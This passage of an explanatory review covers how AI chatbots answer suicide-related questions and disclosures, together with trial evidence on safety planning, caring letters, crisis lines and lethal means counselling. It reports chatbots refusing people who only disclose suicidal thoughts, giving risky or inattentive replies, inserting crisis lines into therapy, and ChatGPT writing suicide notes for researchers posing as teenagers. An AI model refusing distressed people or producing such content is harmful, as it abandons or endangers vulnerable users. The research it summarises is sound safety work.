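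About two thirds of the direct answers to high- and very-high-risk questions included a crisis referral. A referral does not undo the harm if the answer also gave the person a detail they lacked, but giving the detail with a referral is different from giving it alone, and both count the same in the score.

Indirect answers may be warm or cold. Ateev Mehrotra, one of McBain's co-authors, told AP that chatbots mostly "put it right back on the person" by naming a hotline and offering nothing more. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, found more empathy in refusals about suicide and self-harm than in those about any other kind of harm. But around 40% of those refusals took a negative stance, which the researchers regard as morally judgmental. Clinical guidance recommends responding without judgement. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), which deals with people who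 disclose suicidal thoughts, makes a finer distinction between outright refusals and replies that engage with the person and also refer them to someone else.

Some harmful replies contain no method information. AP reports that researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and got ChatGPT to write suicide notes to parents, siblings and friends. A model could answer every question about methods safely and still write such notes.

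Stamatis and colleagues' results suggest that models that answer fewer questions directly don't always give fewer harmful replies. They also gave their models ten of the Center's prompts about suicide and self-harm and had a language model judge whether each reply was harmful. DeepSeek V3 had answered 19% of the 30 questions directly and GPT-5 54%, but nearly equal shares of their replies were judged harmful, 12.5% and 12%. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were only somewhat more direct than GPT-5, but 44% and 29% of their replies were judged harmful. Ash had the lowest share, at 0.4%. The ten prompts differ from the 30 questions, so this isn't a strict comparison.

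The 30 questions also don't cover the information that is probably most important to withhold, such as details tailored to what a person has within reach. Requests for those details usually build on something the person has already said, so single questions without prior conversation can't test how a model handles them.

### When the danger depends on who asks

The clinicians rated questions without knowing who was asking. This hardly matters for the most explicit requests, since nobody has a legitimate need for a chatbot's help in making an attempt more deadly, but it matters a great deal for many others. For example, health agencies publish the most common method of suicide in a country so that people can act on it. A journalist, a parent and a man who has just written that he can't go on might all ask for that information in the same words.

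Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* says that users' intentions are often ambiguous and that the right response is not always clear-cut. A chatbot can sometimes tell what a user intends from the earlier conversation or by asking. The 30-question test leaves out the earlier conversation and gives no credit for asking, so it can penalise a model for giving the journalist his figure or for checking on the man before answering him.

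Companies handle the ambiguity differently. In the March 2026 test, two apps always gave a basic statistic about methods, a third gave it three-quarters of the time, and the other two gave it 2% and 11% of the time. All five always answered a question from someone worried about a friend. So a person trying to help someone else can usually get advice, but may not get the facts about methods that would make it more useful.

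Researchers who study means restriction need method information because their evidence consists largely of deaths counted by method. If a model refuses their questions, they can usually go back to the original data, so they mostly lose time. It would be worse if a researcher used a model to sort thousands of inquest records and nobody noticed that it had skipped the most explicit ones. Clinicians need similar facts for lethal means counselling, such as advising a family which medicines to remove from the house. They can consult colleagues and reference works, but a parent at home late at night may not be able to.

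Refusals may hurt bereaved families the most. A woman whose brother died by suicide may want to know what a term in the coroner's report means, or whether he suffered. If the chatbot replies only with a crisis number, it has misread her question and given her no help with the report. But she may be at risk too, since losing someone to suicide can make it seem more of an option, as it did for most of the people Jones and colleagues interviewed. A good reply would explain the term in plain language, leave out how the method works and ask how she is coping.

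Nobody has measured how often people like her get such a reply, or how much harm a refusal does them. Mehrotra warned that risk-averse lawyers could push companies to refuse any request that contains the word "suicide". The 2026 results suggest that the largest companies have mostly avoided this for questions about public statistics. They have been less consistent on questions about methods, where a partial answer would often serve families, clinicians and people in danger better than a full answer or a refusal.

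## Why do models turn away people who only disclose suicidal thoughts?

Some models turn away a man who writes that he wants to die but asks for nothing. This withholds no method information, because he hasn't requested any. It is a form of over-refusal, which means refusing messages that don't ask for harmful help. *Risk and Refusal*, published in October 2026, measured how often this happens and looked inside several models for the reason. It also found that a model can refuse less and still give worse replies.

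### Eight models and 3,247 posts

The researchers, a team of computer scientists and clinicians, collected 1,504 posts from a Reddit forum where people with suicidal thoughts support each other. They added 1,500 social media posts from a collection made for detecting self-harm, and 243 posts from X that annotators had labelled as self-harm. Eight models then replied to each post under four conditions:

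- The model received the post and an instruction to be kind, clear and helpful.
- It also received labels describing the post. For the Reddit posts, software chose labels based on the interpersonal theory, such as loneliness or feeling like a burden. For the other posts, the label said that the post described self-harm.
- It received no labels, but it did receive a protocol, written with clinicians, for how to reply.
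- It received both the labels and the protocol.

The design separates telling a model what kind of message it has received from telling it how to respond.

The protocol has three levels. At the highest, for someone who may be in crisis, the reply should stay under about 150 words. The model says it is concerned, acknowledges the person's distress, and gives the emergency number and a crisis line. It encourages the person to contact someone they trust who can be with them, and ends by asking whether they are safe and can reach any of this help. It must not give general advice, suggest coping exercises, or try to talk the person out of their feelings. At the middle level, the model asks directly about thoughts of suicide and may suggest one brief way to cope.

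OpenAI's written rules contain no such questions. But like those rules, the protocol never mentions putting distance between the person and a lethal method. A crisis-level reply is also far less than a safety plan, which a clinician writes with the person at risk. The protocol also does not cover what to do if the person declines the referral.

Another model, GPT-5-nano, judged every reply without knowing which model had written it or under which condition. It first decided whether the reply turned the person away. This included explicit refusals, replies that did nothing except pass the person on to someone else, and sympathy so general that it would fit almost any post. The judge then answered 29 yes-or-no questions about risks in the reply, such as whether it missed signs of danger, gave wrong information or agreed with a harmful belief. A single yes made the reply risky. The results for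 the Reddit posts were as follows:

| Model | Turned away, post alone | Turned away, with labels | Turned away, with protocol | Risky, post alone | Risky, with labels | Risky, with protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 21.5% | 18.6% | 10.7% | 49.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 55.5% | 71.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.3% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 39.4% | 56.7% | 3.1% |
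| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 26.5% | 26.7% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 64.4% | 3.0% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 63.9% | 62.6% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 48.8% | 49.9% | 2.7% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 17.8% | 18.6% | 2.2% |

Two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, accounted for most of the refusals. When given only the post, Phi-4-mini turned away 21% to 28% of people, depending on the set of posts, and Llama-3.1-8B turned away 10% to 19%. GPT-4o-mini turned away at most 7%, and the other five models each turned away less than 3%. The researchers do not describe removing posts that asked for method information, so a few of these refusals may have been justified.

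Risky replies were much more common than refusals, and models that refused more often did not necessarily give more risky replies. MedGemma, which Google adapted for medical uses, turned away fewer than 1% of the people on Reddit but gave the highest share of risky replies. In nearly every model, most of the risk came from replies that overlooked signs of danger or distress.

### Labels without instructions

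The labels made some models engage more often. Llama-3.1-8B turned away 1.2% of the people on Reddit, down from 12.9%. But the share of its replies that were risky rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. That share also rose significantly in three other models and did not fall significantly in any model.

On the other two sets of posts, the labels had mixed effects. Risky replies fell significantly in five of the 16 comparisons and rose in three. The largest rise was in Gemma-3-27B's replies to the posts from X. With the label, the share of its replies that overlooked distress fell from 12% to 6%, but the share containing inaccurate information rose from 14% to 63%. The inaccurate information included irrelevant or unreliable sources of help and unnecessary advice to escalate.

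The wording of the instructions may explain part of this. The researchers gave the models the labels and told them not to mention the labels explicitly. A model that applied this instruction too broadly might avoid naming suicide at all, and the judge would mark it down for missing the danger.

### How much the protocol helped

The protocol alone significantly reduced risky replies in 22 of 24 comparisons (eight models on three sets of posts). Together with the labels, it did so in all 24. It also reduced refusals among the models that refused most, although Phi-4-mini still turned away about one in ten people on Reddit with the protocol alone.

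Both exceptions involved the posts from X. One was Gemini-3.8-Flash. When it received the protocol alone, it had to judge how serious each post was, and the share of its replies that overlooked distress rose from 8% to 15%. It had probably treated some posts about self-harm as routine, and the protocol discourages bringing up suicide at the lowest level of seriousness. When the researchers set the level from the human labels instead, the share fell to zero. So recognising danger helps, provided the model is also told how to respond.

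These reductions partly result from the test's design. The judge checks whether a reply misses signs of suicide risk or fails to defer to professionals, and the protocol includes instructions to name the danger and give a crisis line. A short reply that offers no advice also contains little that could be wrong.

The 29 questions come from the scoring scheme in *RubRIX*, which Goel, Lee and colleagues (2026) developed with clinicians to assess chatbots' advice to people caring for relatives with dementia. After models revised their replies once using feedback from the scheme, the risks it detected fell by 45% to 98%. Clinicians who read the revised replies also thought they had improved, so the gain was not limited to the scores. But a model can evidently score much better when told what the scheme rewards, and the clinicians' protocol includes much of that information.

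Even so, it is sensible for a model to name the danger, ask whether the person is safe and give a correct phone number. A page of instructions was enough to make eight models do this fairly consistently. A company whose chatbot still turns people away could try similar instructions without retraining the model.

### A refusal signal learned from other requests

To find out why models refuse disclosures, the researchers examined six models whose internal workings can be inspected. A language model represents each message it reads as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations for 255 harmful requests, none of which mentioned suicide or self-harm, and 255 harmless ones. They averaged the activations in each group and subtracted one average from the other.

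The result, called a refusal direction, works like a scale with harmless requests towards one end and harmful ones towards the other. Any new message has a position on it, and in all six models these positions separated new harmful requests from new harmless ones almost perfectly.

The researchers then placed the posts about suicide and self-harm on the same scale, which they had built without using these posts. The posts that a model refused still tended to lie nearer the harmful end. If one post that Llama-3.1-8B explicitly refused and one that it engaged with are picked at random, the refused post lies nearer the harmful end 88% to 93% of the time, depending on the set of posts, compared with 50% by chance. For Phi-4-mini, the figure is 73% to 90%.

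The other four models refused so few posts that the researchers could test only some of these models. Gemma-3-27B fitted the pattern on the one set where it refused enough posts to test. The scale predicted gpt-oss-20b's refusals fairly well on Reddit but no better than chance on the self-harm collection, although each result is based on only about 20 refusals.

The most likely explanation is that safety training taught these models to refuse dangerous requests, and that a message full of words about death and self-harm triggers the same response even though it asks for nothing dangerous. Developers may sometimes have trained models directly to refuse such messages. By one account, OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required the chatbot to refuse all conversations about self-harm. The researchers caution that their results do not establish that the models interpret a disclosure as a harmful request.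 Different kinds of message could trigger the same refusal for different reasons.

### Why fewer refusals did not mean better replies

The researchers tested whether removing refusals would make replies safer, as it should if refusal were the main problem. They suppressed the refusal signal inside Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, using groups of posts, about half of which the model had refused. Refusals fell sharply. On the Reddit posts, the share of people Llama-3.1-8B turned away fell from 34% to less than 1%.

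However, risky replies became more common in five of the six comparisons and stayed level in the sixth. On Reddit they rose from 48% to 72% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 45% to 71% for Phi-4-mini. Both models also mentioned the risk of suicide or self-harm less often. Some of the refusals had apparently acknowledged the danger, but the replies that replaced them often did not.

If the man whose marriage had ended wrote only that he had been thinking about killing himself, a chatbot could reply with a page of suggestions about sleep, exercise and meeting new people after a divorce. That reply would not be a refusal, and it would mention his circumstances, but it would ignore the most important thing he had said. To do better, a model has to recognise what the message means, decide that nothing in it needs refusing, and write a reply suited to a person in danger. Suppressing refusal affects only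 the second step.

A small exploratory analysis in the same paper supports this distinction. The researchers traced which concepts had influenced 20 inattentive replies from three other small models. Concepts related to distress or suicide risk were often active, but writing habits such as hedging, apologising or sounding like a forum post seemed to shape the replies more. The analysis is only descriptive, and the researchers had to substitute a related model for one of the three.

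They also ran the opposite test, in which they gave Phi-4-mini the protocol and then restored part of its tendency to refuse. On Reddit it turned away 10.5% of people, up from 1.7%, but only 3.7% of its replies were risky. Most of the protocol's benefit therefore came from improving what the model wrote rather than from making it refuse less.

The same test shows that a low risk score is poor evidence that refusing did no harm. On the self-harm collection, Phi-4-mini with its refusals restored turned away 47% of people, yet the judge found fewer than 10% of its replies risky. None of the 29 questions used to measure risk covers whether a reply refused to engage, so a refusal can pass them all if it names the danger and gives a crisis line, however it feels to the person who receives it.

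### A model that seldom invited people to say more

A model can also withdraw without refusing anything. For *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), Judd, Vaz and colleagues recruited 43 therapists and trainees in the United States to play fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each client sent seven messages, each introducing one known risk factor, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or a diagnosis of depression. The therapists put scripted statements into their own words, then marked what each of the model's 829 replies contained.

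Nearly every reply expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support, but only 41% named a specific source of help and only 14% invited the client to say more. Judd and colleagues estimate that the model would acknowledge danger 85% of the time if a client's first message was about self-injury without suicidal intent, but only 27% of the time if it was about past suicidal thoughts.

As the risk factors added up, the model acknowledged danger more often and invited further conversation less often. By the seventh message, it was about a sixth as likely to offer an invitation as at the start. Therapists consider the invitation important because someone who keeps talking may reveal how much danger they are in, and may feel less abandoned.

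The study can't show that the growing danger caused the withdrawal. Every message added a risk factor, so the conversation grew longer and more serious at the same time. Seven messages about a neutral topic might have produced the same decline. The therapists were also told not to adjust their messages to the model's replies, so a client never took up an invitation to keep talking or objected when there wasn't one. The study tested only one model, so the 14% can't be generalized to other chatbots. The more useful finding is that a reply can be warm without being open, and so may leave the person with no reason to write back.

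### Crisis lines in the middle of therapy

Crisis referrals can be misplaced too. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) had four models play the therapist in 250 artificial scenes from prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress. Patients recount a traumatic memory in detail and learn that they can bear the distress. A therapist who interrupts to calm them can undo the exercise.

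Three other models judged the replies. In 274 of the cases they flagged, the model playing the therapist inappropriately brought up a crisis line or emergency services. One model sometimes treated the memory as an ongoing emergency. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite produced 139 of the 274 cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced two. A model with safety training can therefore leave out a crisis line when it isn't needed.

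In a second test, the models helped clients question an unhelpful thought, an exercise from cognitive behavioural therapy. When Suhas and colleagues added signs of serious distress, such as thoughts of self-harm, to 29 of these exercises, Qwen 3.5 122B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did almost as well as before, but GPT-OSS-20B and Sonnet 4.6 did worse. GPT-OSS-20B left about three in ten exercises incomplete, compared with fewer than one in ten without the added distress. Sonnet 4.6 typically acknowledged what the client had said, completed the exercise and then checked on the client's safety. At least one judge objected to such a safety message in 31% of Sonnet 4.6's replies.

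Suhas and colleagues count these checks as interference with the therapy. But a client who mentions in passing that he has thought of hurting himself has made a disclosure, and the protocol in *Risk and Refusal* would require the model to ask about it. The protocol seems right here, because asking at the end of an exercise would disrupt the therapy very little, and the client may have brought up the thoughts hoping someone would ask.

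The paper's title also claims more than its evidence supports. The researchers did not compare any model with a version that lacked safety training, so they can't show that the training caused these replies. No clinician scored the replies, and the judges often disagreed about whether a reply was appropriate for therapy. One judge's scores averaged 0.52 out of 1, while another's averaged 0.90.

The paper's most striking result, a sharp drop in quality when patients were at imminent risk, depends on six scenes. In at least one, the patient was remembering being held hostage. The paper also reports two different scores for Sonnet 4.6 on these scenes, 0.72 and 0.33. The misplaced crisis lines are better evidence, because anyone can check whether a reply mentions one.

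### How people experience a refusal

None of these three studies measured how the replies affected anyone. The people who wrote the posts in *Risk and Refusal* wrote them for other people and never saw the models' replies. Therapists played the clients in the second study, and the patients in the third were artificial. The posts were also single messages, so a model could not correct a poor first reply. Most of the models were small, so the results may not apply to the largest chatbots now in use.

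*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence about people. The researchers surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. They asked about many kinds of refusal, most of them unrelated to suicide. In the interviews, users described feeling ashamed, betrayed or watched. Some disliked gentle changes of subject as much as blunt refusals, and one woman preferred blunt refusals because she could at least tell what was happening.

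Some professionals worried about people who were already in despair. One said that a hopeless person would probably take a refusal to mean that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". If the interpersonal theory is right, the refusal could deepen that person's feeling of having nobody to turn to. In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) propose the name "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for this kind of harm, but they argue for it mainly from psychotherapy theory and offer no new data.

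The survey ratings were milder than the interviews. Respondents read about refusals and rated them on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users' ratings averaged 3.64 and professionals' averaged 4.07, both close to the midpoint. Respondents also thought the effects would be better in the long term than in the first few hours. Tang and colleagues had taken most of these examples from complaints in the news and on Reddit, so a more typical set of refusals might have scored higher.

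Most of the professionals still favoured referring people to human help, because they did not trust a chatbot to handle a crisis. One user had felt angry and sad when ChatGPT stopped talking to him, as though he were losing a friend. Looking back, he thought ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help, and wished he had listened sooner. He also felt lucky that he lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre.

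## What can a conversation between people do to suicide risk?

The professionals who wanted chatbots to refer people to human help assumed that human help works. Trials partly support that assumption. Results are most consistent when helpers make a plan with the person and then keep in touch, but few trials show a reduction in deaths.

A trial can count suicides only among the people it recruits, while studies of gas and pesticides could count every suicide in a country. *Acute‐Phase Interventions After Self‐Harm for Preventing Suicide and Recurrence* (Roncete, Farhat and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 439 in every 100,000 people die by suicide in the year after they come to a health service for self-harm. That is 37 times the rate in the general population, but in a trial of 1,000 such patients, only four or five would be expected to die by suicide within that year. Most trials therefore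 measure attempts, suicidal thoughts or attendance at appointments.

### Safety plans with follow-up calls

When a clinician and a person at risk write a safety plan, they start with the signs that a crisis is beginning, then list things the person can do alone to get through it. Next they list people and places that offer distraction, then people to ask for help, then professionals and emergency services. They also agree on steps to make lethal methods harder to reach.

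The best-known study is *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care* (Stanley, Brown and colleagues, 2018), which covered 1,640 patients at nine emergency departments for American veterans. At five of them, staff wrote a safety plan with each patient, then phoned at least twice, starting within 72 hours, to ask how the patient was, go over the plan and encourage them to start treatment. The other four gave their usual care. Over six months, 3.03% of patients who got the plan and calls showed suicidal behaviour, which included preparations and broken-off attempts, compared with 5.29% of those who got usual care. That is one person fewer for every 44 patients. Those who got the plan and calls also had about twice the odds of attending a mental health appointment.

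Stanley and colleagues compared hospitals that ran the programme with similar hospitals that did not, so other differences between the hospitals could explain part of the result. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* calls this a randomised trial, but it was not one. Every patient in the programme was also supposed to get both the plan and the calls, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

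A second large study has the same two weaknesses. Brown University (2017) describes a trial led by the psychologist Ivan Miller with nearly 1,400 patients at eight hospitals. Each hospital went through three periods in turn: usual care, usual care with extra screening, and a full programme that added guidance on safety planning and regular phone calls. In the year after their visit, 22.9% of patients from the first period attempted suicide, compared with 21.5% from the second and 18.3% from the third. Patients in the full programme had a 20% lower risk of a new attempt than those who received usual care. Screening seems to have achieved little without follow-up.

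Researchers have since randomised the dates on which clinics start such a programme, so a general trend is less likely to explain the result. In one of these trials, eight emergency departments improved their screening and safety planning, and suicides and suicide-related hospital visits together fell by 43%. Visits are far more common than deaths, so this is only weak evidence that deaths fell.

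*Effectiveness of Integrating Suicide Care in Primary Care* (2024) reports on 19 practices in Washington State that also began suicide care at random dates. Attempts and deaths within 90 days of a visit fell from 6.0 to 4.5 per 10,000 patients, while recorded safety plans rose from 32.8 to 38.3 per 10,000. If the additional plans caused the whole fall, about one in four of them prevented an attempt. That is hard to believe, since the figure was one in 44 among veterans who had come to an emergency department. The practices introduced care for depression and substance use at the same time, which probably contributed to the fall.

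Nuij and colleagues (2021), in *Safety planning type interventions for suicide prevention*, pooled six studies with 3,536 participants. People who received a safety plan or something similar had a 43% lower risk of suicidal behaviour, but no fewer suicidal thoughts. House (2022), in a reply also titled *Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention*, called them "too sanguine" for concluding that safety planning works. The criticism is fair of the plan alone, since some of the strongest results come from programmes that added phone calls. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations* also finds that safety planning looks more effective as part of a larger programme than by itself.

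If the pooled result is right, people went on thinking about suicide but acted on the thoughts less often. That would fit the theories in which suicidal thoughts and suicidal acts have different causes. A study that measures only suicidal thoughts could then miss the benefit of a safety plan.

The evidence for young people is much poorer. *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten studies, all from the United States, and could pool five. Safety planning did not reduce suicidal thoughts, attempts or returns to hospital. The studies had between 36 and 250 participants, so they could easily have missed a real effect. Only four of the ten reported that the plan covered access to lethal methods, which may be its most useful part.

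### Letters, postcards and phone calls

The psychiatrist Jerome Motto wanted to know whether it would help simply to let people know that someone remembered them. He and the statistician Alan Bostrom randomly assigned 843 patients to receive either short personal letters over five years or nothing. *Development and Implementation of Postdischarge Text Messages to Adolescents With Suicidal Thoughts* explains that the patients had been in a psychiatric hospital and had refused further treatment or dropped out of it. The letters expressed concern and asked for nothing. Fewer people in the group that got letters died by suicide. The difference was clear in the first two years, then shrank, and was gone after 14 years.

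Later trials of "caring contacts", as researchers now call such messages, have had less consistent results. *One Size Does Not Fit All* describes a trial with American military personnel who had been suicidal. Those who received caring text messages were less likely to report any suicidal thoughts over the following year, and fewer of them attempted suicide. But the trial's two main measures, current suicidal thoughts and incidents that led to a hospital stay or evacuation, did not differ between the groups. *Preliminary Support for a Technology-Enhanced Suicide Prevention Intervention for College Students* summarizes the research as showing some benefit for self-reported attempts after a year and mixed results for deaths and hospital visits.

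The University of Washington's *VA caring letters trial shows mixed results* reports that, in the largest study, sending letters to veterans who had called a crisis line did not reduce suicide attempts but did increase their use of mental health services. The article describes the study as a random trial of more than 102,000 people, but the researchers randomised only who signed the letters. Each veteran received nine letters over a year from either a clinician or another veteran, according to The Incidental Economist's *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans*, and attempts were about equally common in both groups. To find out whether letters helped at all, the researchers had to compare recipients with callers who had received none, without randomisation. The study is therefore weaker evidence against caring letters than its size suggests.

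The recipients also differed. Motto's patients had cut ties with the hospital, so a letter may have been the only sign that anyone there still thought of them. The veterans had phoned for help themselves and could already turn to a large health service. A letter may matter more to someone who hears from nobody else, although no trial has tested this directly.

A World Health Organization programme involves more contact than letters do. Patients who have attempted suicide get an hour of information and advice, then nine phone calls or visits over 18 months. The WHO tested it in a trial of 1,867 patients in five low- and middle-income countries, including Sri Lanka. In the group that received the programme, 0.2% died by suicide, compared with 2.2% in the group that received usual care, though this difference is based on only 20 deaths.

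Riblet and colleagues (2017), in *Strategies to prevent death by suicide*, examined 72 randomised trials of every kind of treatment, including drugs, and found that only this programme significantly reduced suicides. Two reviews from March 2026 cover a wider range of short treatments and follow-up contacts. Roncete and colleagues included people who had harmed themselves within the past month, whether or not they had meant to die. Homan, Marciniak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt*, included only adults who had attempted suicide. The odds ratios below compare people who received the help with people who did not, and a figure under 1 means that those who received it did better.

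| Review | Trials pooled | Outcome | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riblet and colleagues | 3 | Suicide | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.42) |
| Roncete and colleagues | 7 | Suicide, after more than a year | 0.34 (0.15 to 0.79) |
| Roncete and colleagues | 7 | Repeated self-harm, after more than a year | 0.77 (0.53 to 1.12) |
| Homan and colleagues | 23 | Another suicide attempt | 0.72 (0.54 to 0.95) |

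If 15 in every 100 people would otherwise make another attempt, an odds ratio of 0.72 would reduce that to about 11. Homan and colleagues' result may be too favourable, because small trials with disappointing results often go unpublished. When they adjusted for this, the odds ratio rose to 0.84 and was no longer statistically significant, though the adjustment is unreliable when trials differ as much as these do. The paper rates the certainty of this result as moderate in its summary but low or very low in the main text.

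Oddly, the results look better for suicide than for attempts and self-harm. Deaths also fell in Sri Lanka while poisonings did not, but there the products had become less lethal. Phone calls don't make a method less lethal, though they may lead someone to remove it from the house. Chance may explain part of this. Roncete and colleagues calculate that the true odds ratio for suicide in a new setting could be anywhere from 0.07 to 1.62, which includes a harmful effect. When they added trials in which nobody had died, the estimated effect became weaker (0.50), but the range narrowed to between 0.27 and 0.94.

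Problem-solving therapy, in which a therapist helps the person define a problem, think of solutions and try one, had a similar result. It was associated with fewer suicides after six to twelve months (odds ratio 0.45), but a further analysis showed no benefit after that.

These trials also provide less evidence about men, who account for most suicides in most countries. About two thirds of participants in the trials that Roncete and colleagues reviewed were women. *Effectiveness and gender-tailoring of suicide prevention interventions for men* found no randomised trial with a significant effect on men's suicidal thoughts or attempts.

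### What helps on a crisis line

Researchers can hardly leave half the callers to a crisis line unanswered, so they mostly compare callers' states at the start and end of a call. *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* (Gould, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) did this with 1,085 suicidal callers to eight American centres. Their intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain all fell during the call. The researchers reached 380 of them again, on average about two weeks later. Hopelessness and pain had fallen further, but 43% had had suicidal thoughts since the call and nearly 3% had made an attempt. When asked what had been helpful, about one in nine said the call had stopped them from harming or killing themselves.

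People tend to call when they feel worst, and many would have felt somewhat better an hour later anyway. The people the researchers could reach may also have been doing better than those they couldn't. So the study is good evidence that callers are calmer by the end of the call, but much weaker evidence that the call calmed them.

Comparing calls with each other partly avoids this problem. For *Which Helper Behaviors and Intervention Styles Are Related to Better Short-Term Outcomes in Telephone Crisis Intervention?* (2007), Mishara, Chagnon and colleagues listened in on 2,611 calls to 14 centres. Calls went better when the helper showed empathy and respect, made good contact and worked on the problem with the caller. Active listening, in which the helper mainly reflects back what the caller has said, was not related to better outcomes, although many centres taught it. Callers who are easier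 to help may bring out more warmth in a helper, so it is uncertain whether the helpers' behaviour caused the better outcomes.

In *Impact of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training on the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2013), Gould, Cross and colleagues randomised when each of 17 centres received a two-day course in helping suicidal people, then rated calls from 1,410 suicidal callers. Those who spoke to a trained counsellor seemed less depressed, less suicidal, less overwhelmed and more hopeful by the end of the call. The course did not make counsellors assess risk more thoroughly. The improvements were linked to trained counsellors exploring callers' reasons for living and talking about friends or relatives who could help. The raters judged callers only by what they could hear, and did not find out what happened afterwards.

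A crisis line helps only people willing to call it. Saltz and Leibowicz heard from people with experience of suicidal crises that some avoid helplines for fear that the counsellor will send the police or that they will be put in a psychiatric ward against their will. When a helper gives such a person a number, it is useful to ask whether they would call it and, if not, whom they would call instead.

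### Asking about suicide directly

*Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs* (Gould, Marrocco and colleagues, 2005) found that high school pupils who were asked about suicide were no more distressed or suicidal afterwards than pupils who were not. The study tested the common worry that asking someone about suicide could give them the idea. In six New York State high schools, 2,342 pupils filled in two surveys, two days apart. Half of them, chosen at random by class, had questions about suicide in their first survey. Among pupils who were depressed or had attempted suicide before, those who had been asked were, if anything, slightly better off.

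DeCou and Schumann (2018) pooled 13 studies in *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* and found no significant harm either. These studies mostly followed people for a short time and could not have detected a rare bad reaction. The researchers were also ready to help anyone who turned out to be in danger, so the studies show that asking about suicide is safe when someone is prepared to deal with the answer. They don't cover what happens when a person says yes and gets no useful response.

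Gatekeeper training, best known in the form of QPR (question, persuade and refer), teaches laypeople to ask in this way. Trainees usually gain knowledge and confidence, but it is doubtful that fewer people attempt suicide as a result. The largest test compared three programmes with a control group among about 11,000 pupils at schools in ten European countries. According to *Community-based mental health interventions for reducing youth suicidal thoughts and behaviours*, only Youth Aware of Mental Health, in which the pupils themselves discussed and role-played how to deal with stress and crises, significantly reduced attempts. QPR training for teachers, one of the other two programmes, did not significantly reduce them.

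Some evidence on deaths comes from the United States, where a federal programme paid for gatekeeper training in many counties. *Impact of the Garrett Lee Smith Youth Suicide Prevention Program on Suicide Mortality* (Walrath, Garraza and colleagues, 2015) found 1.33 fewer suicides per 100,000 people aged 10 to 24 in the year after training than in similar counties without it. The difference did not last beyond that year. Counties were not assigned at random, and most used the money for other kinds of prevention as well.

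Gatekeeper training can show a weak result even if a gatekeeper's questions help. A teacher may take the course and never meet a suicidal pupil, or meet one and not notice. A pupil who is referred may also be put on a waiting list.

### Talking about access to a method

Lethal means counselling uses conversation to restrict access to means of suicide. Sarchiapone and colleagues cite research in which three quarters of people who took pesticides in order to die used a product that was in the home or close by. A relative can sometimes remove such products the same evening as the conversation, while a law may take years to change what is in a home.

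The counselling usually goes like this:

1. The helper explains that the most dangerous feelings often pass, and that distance from a method gives them time to.
2. The helper asks which methods the person has thought about and what is within reach. Where many people own guns, the helper asks about guns in any case.
3. Together, and with the family if the person agrees, they choose a way to create distance. A relative might store a gun somewhere else or take charge of the medicines in the house.
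4. They settle who will do this, and when.
5. The helper checks later that it has happened.

In the example of the man who wrote to a chatbot after his marriage ended, the sister could do the third step. The second step requires naming methods but not explaining them, so a helper who avoids the subject altogether can't do it.

Conversations about safe storage can lead people to store guns and medicines more safely. In *Lethal Means Counseling, Distribution of Cable Locks, and Safe Firearm Storage Practices* (2021), Anestis, Bryan and colleagues randomly assigned 232 gun owners in the Mississippi National Guard to a conversation about storing guns safely or about another health topic, and to receive free locks or none. Both the conversation and the locks led more of the gun owners to lock up their guns. In *Changes in Firearm and Medication Storage Practices in Homes of Youths at Risk for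 Suicide* (2020), Miller, Salhi and colleagues tested counselling for the parents of young people whom emergency departments had seen for suicide risk. More families secured their medicines, but the result for guns was inconclusive.

No trial has yet shown that the counselling prevents deaths. The argument for it rests on two findings, that counselling changes people's access to lethal means and that reducing such access has saved lives. The second finding comes mainly from measures that covered everyone and that nobody could easily undo, whereas a gun owner who locks up a gun usually keeps the key and can unlock it again.

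*Effectiveness of Household Lockable Pesticide Storage to Reduce Pesticide Self-Poisoning in Rural Asia* (Pearson, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2017) reports a large trial in Sri Lanka in which farming households in 90 villages received lockable containers and households in 90 other villages did not. Over three years, pesticide self-poisoning was about as common in both groups (rate ratio 0.93, confidence interval 0.80 to 1.08). The containers stayed in or near the home, and many households stopped locking them. People who receive counselling may be more careful, because someone already knows they are in danger, whereas the trial included all households. Still, the trial suggests that another person should hold the key or the item should leave the house, and that somebody should go back and check.

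### Conversations that raise risk

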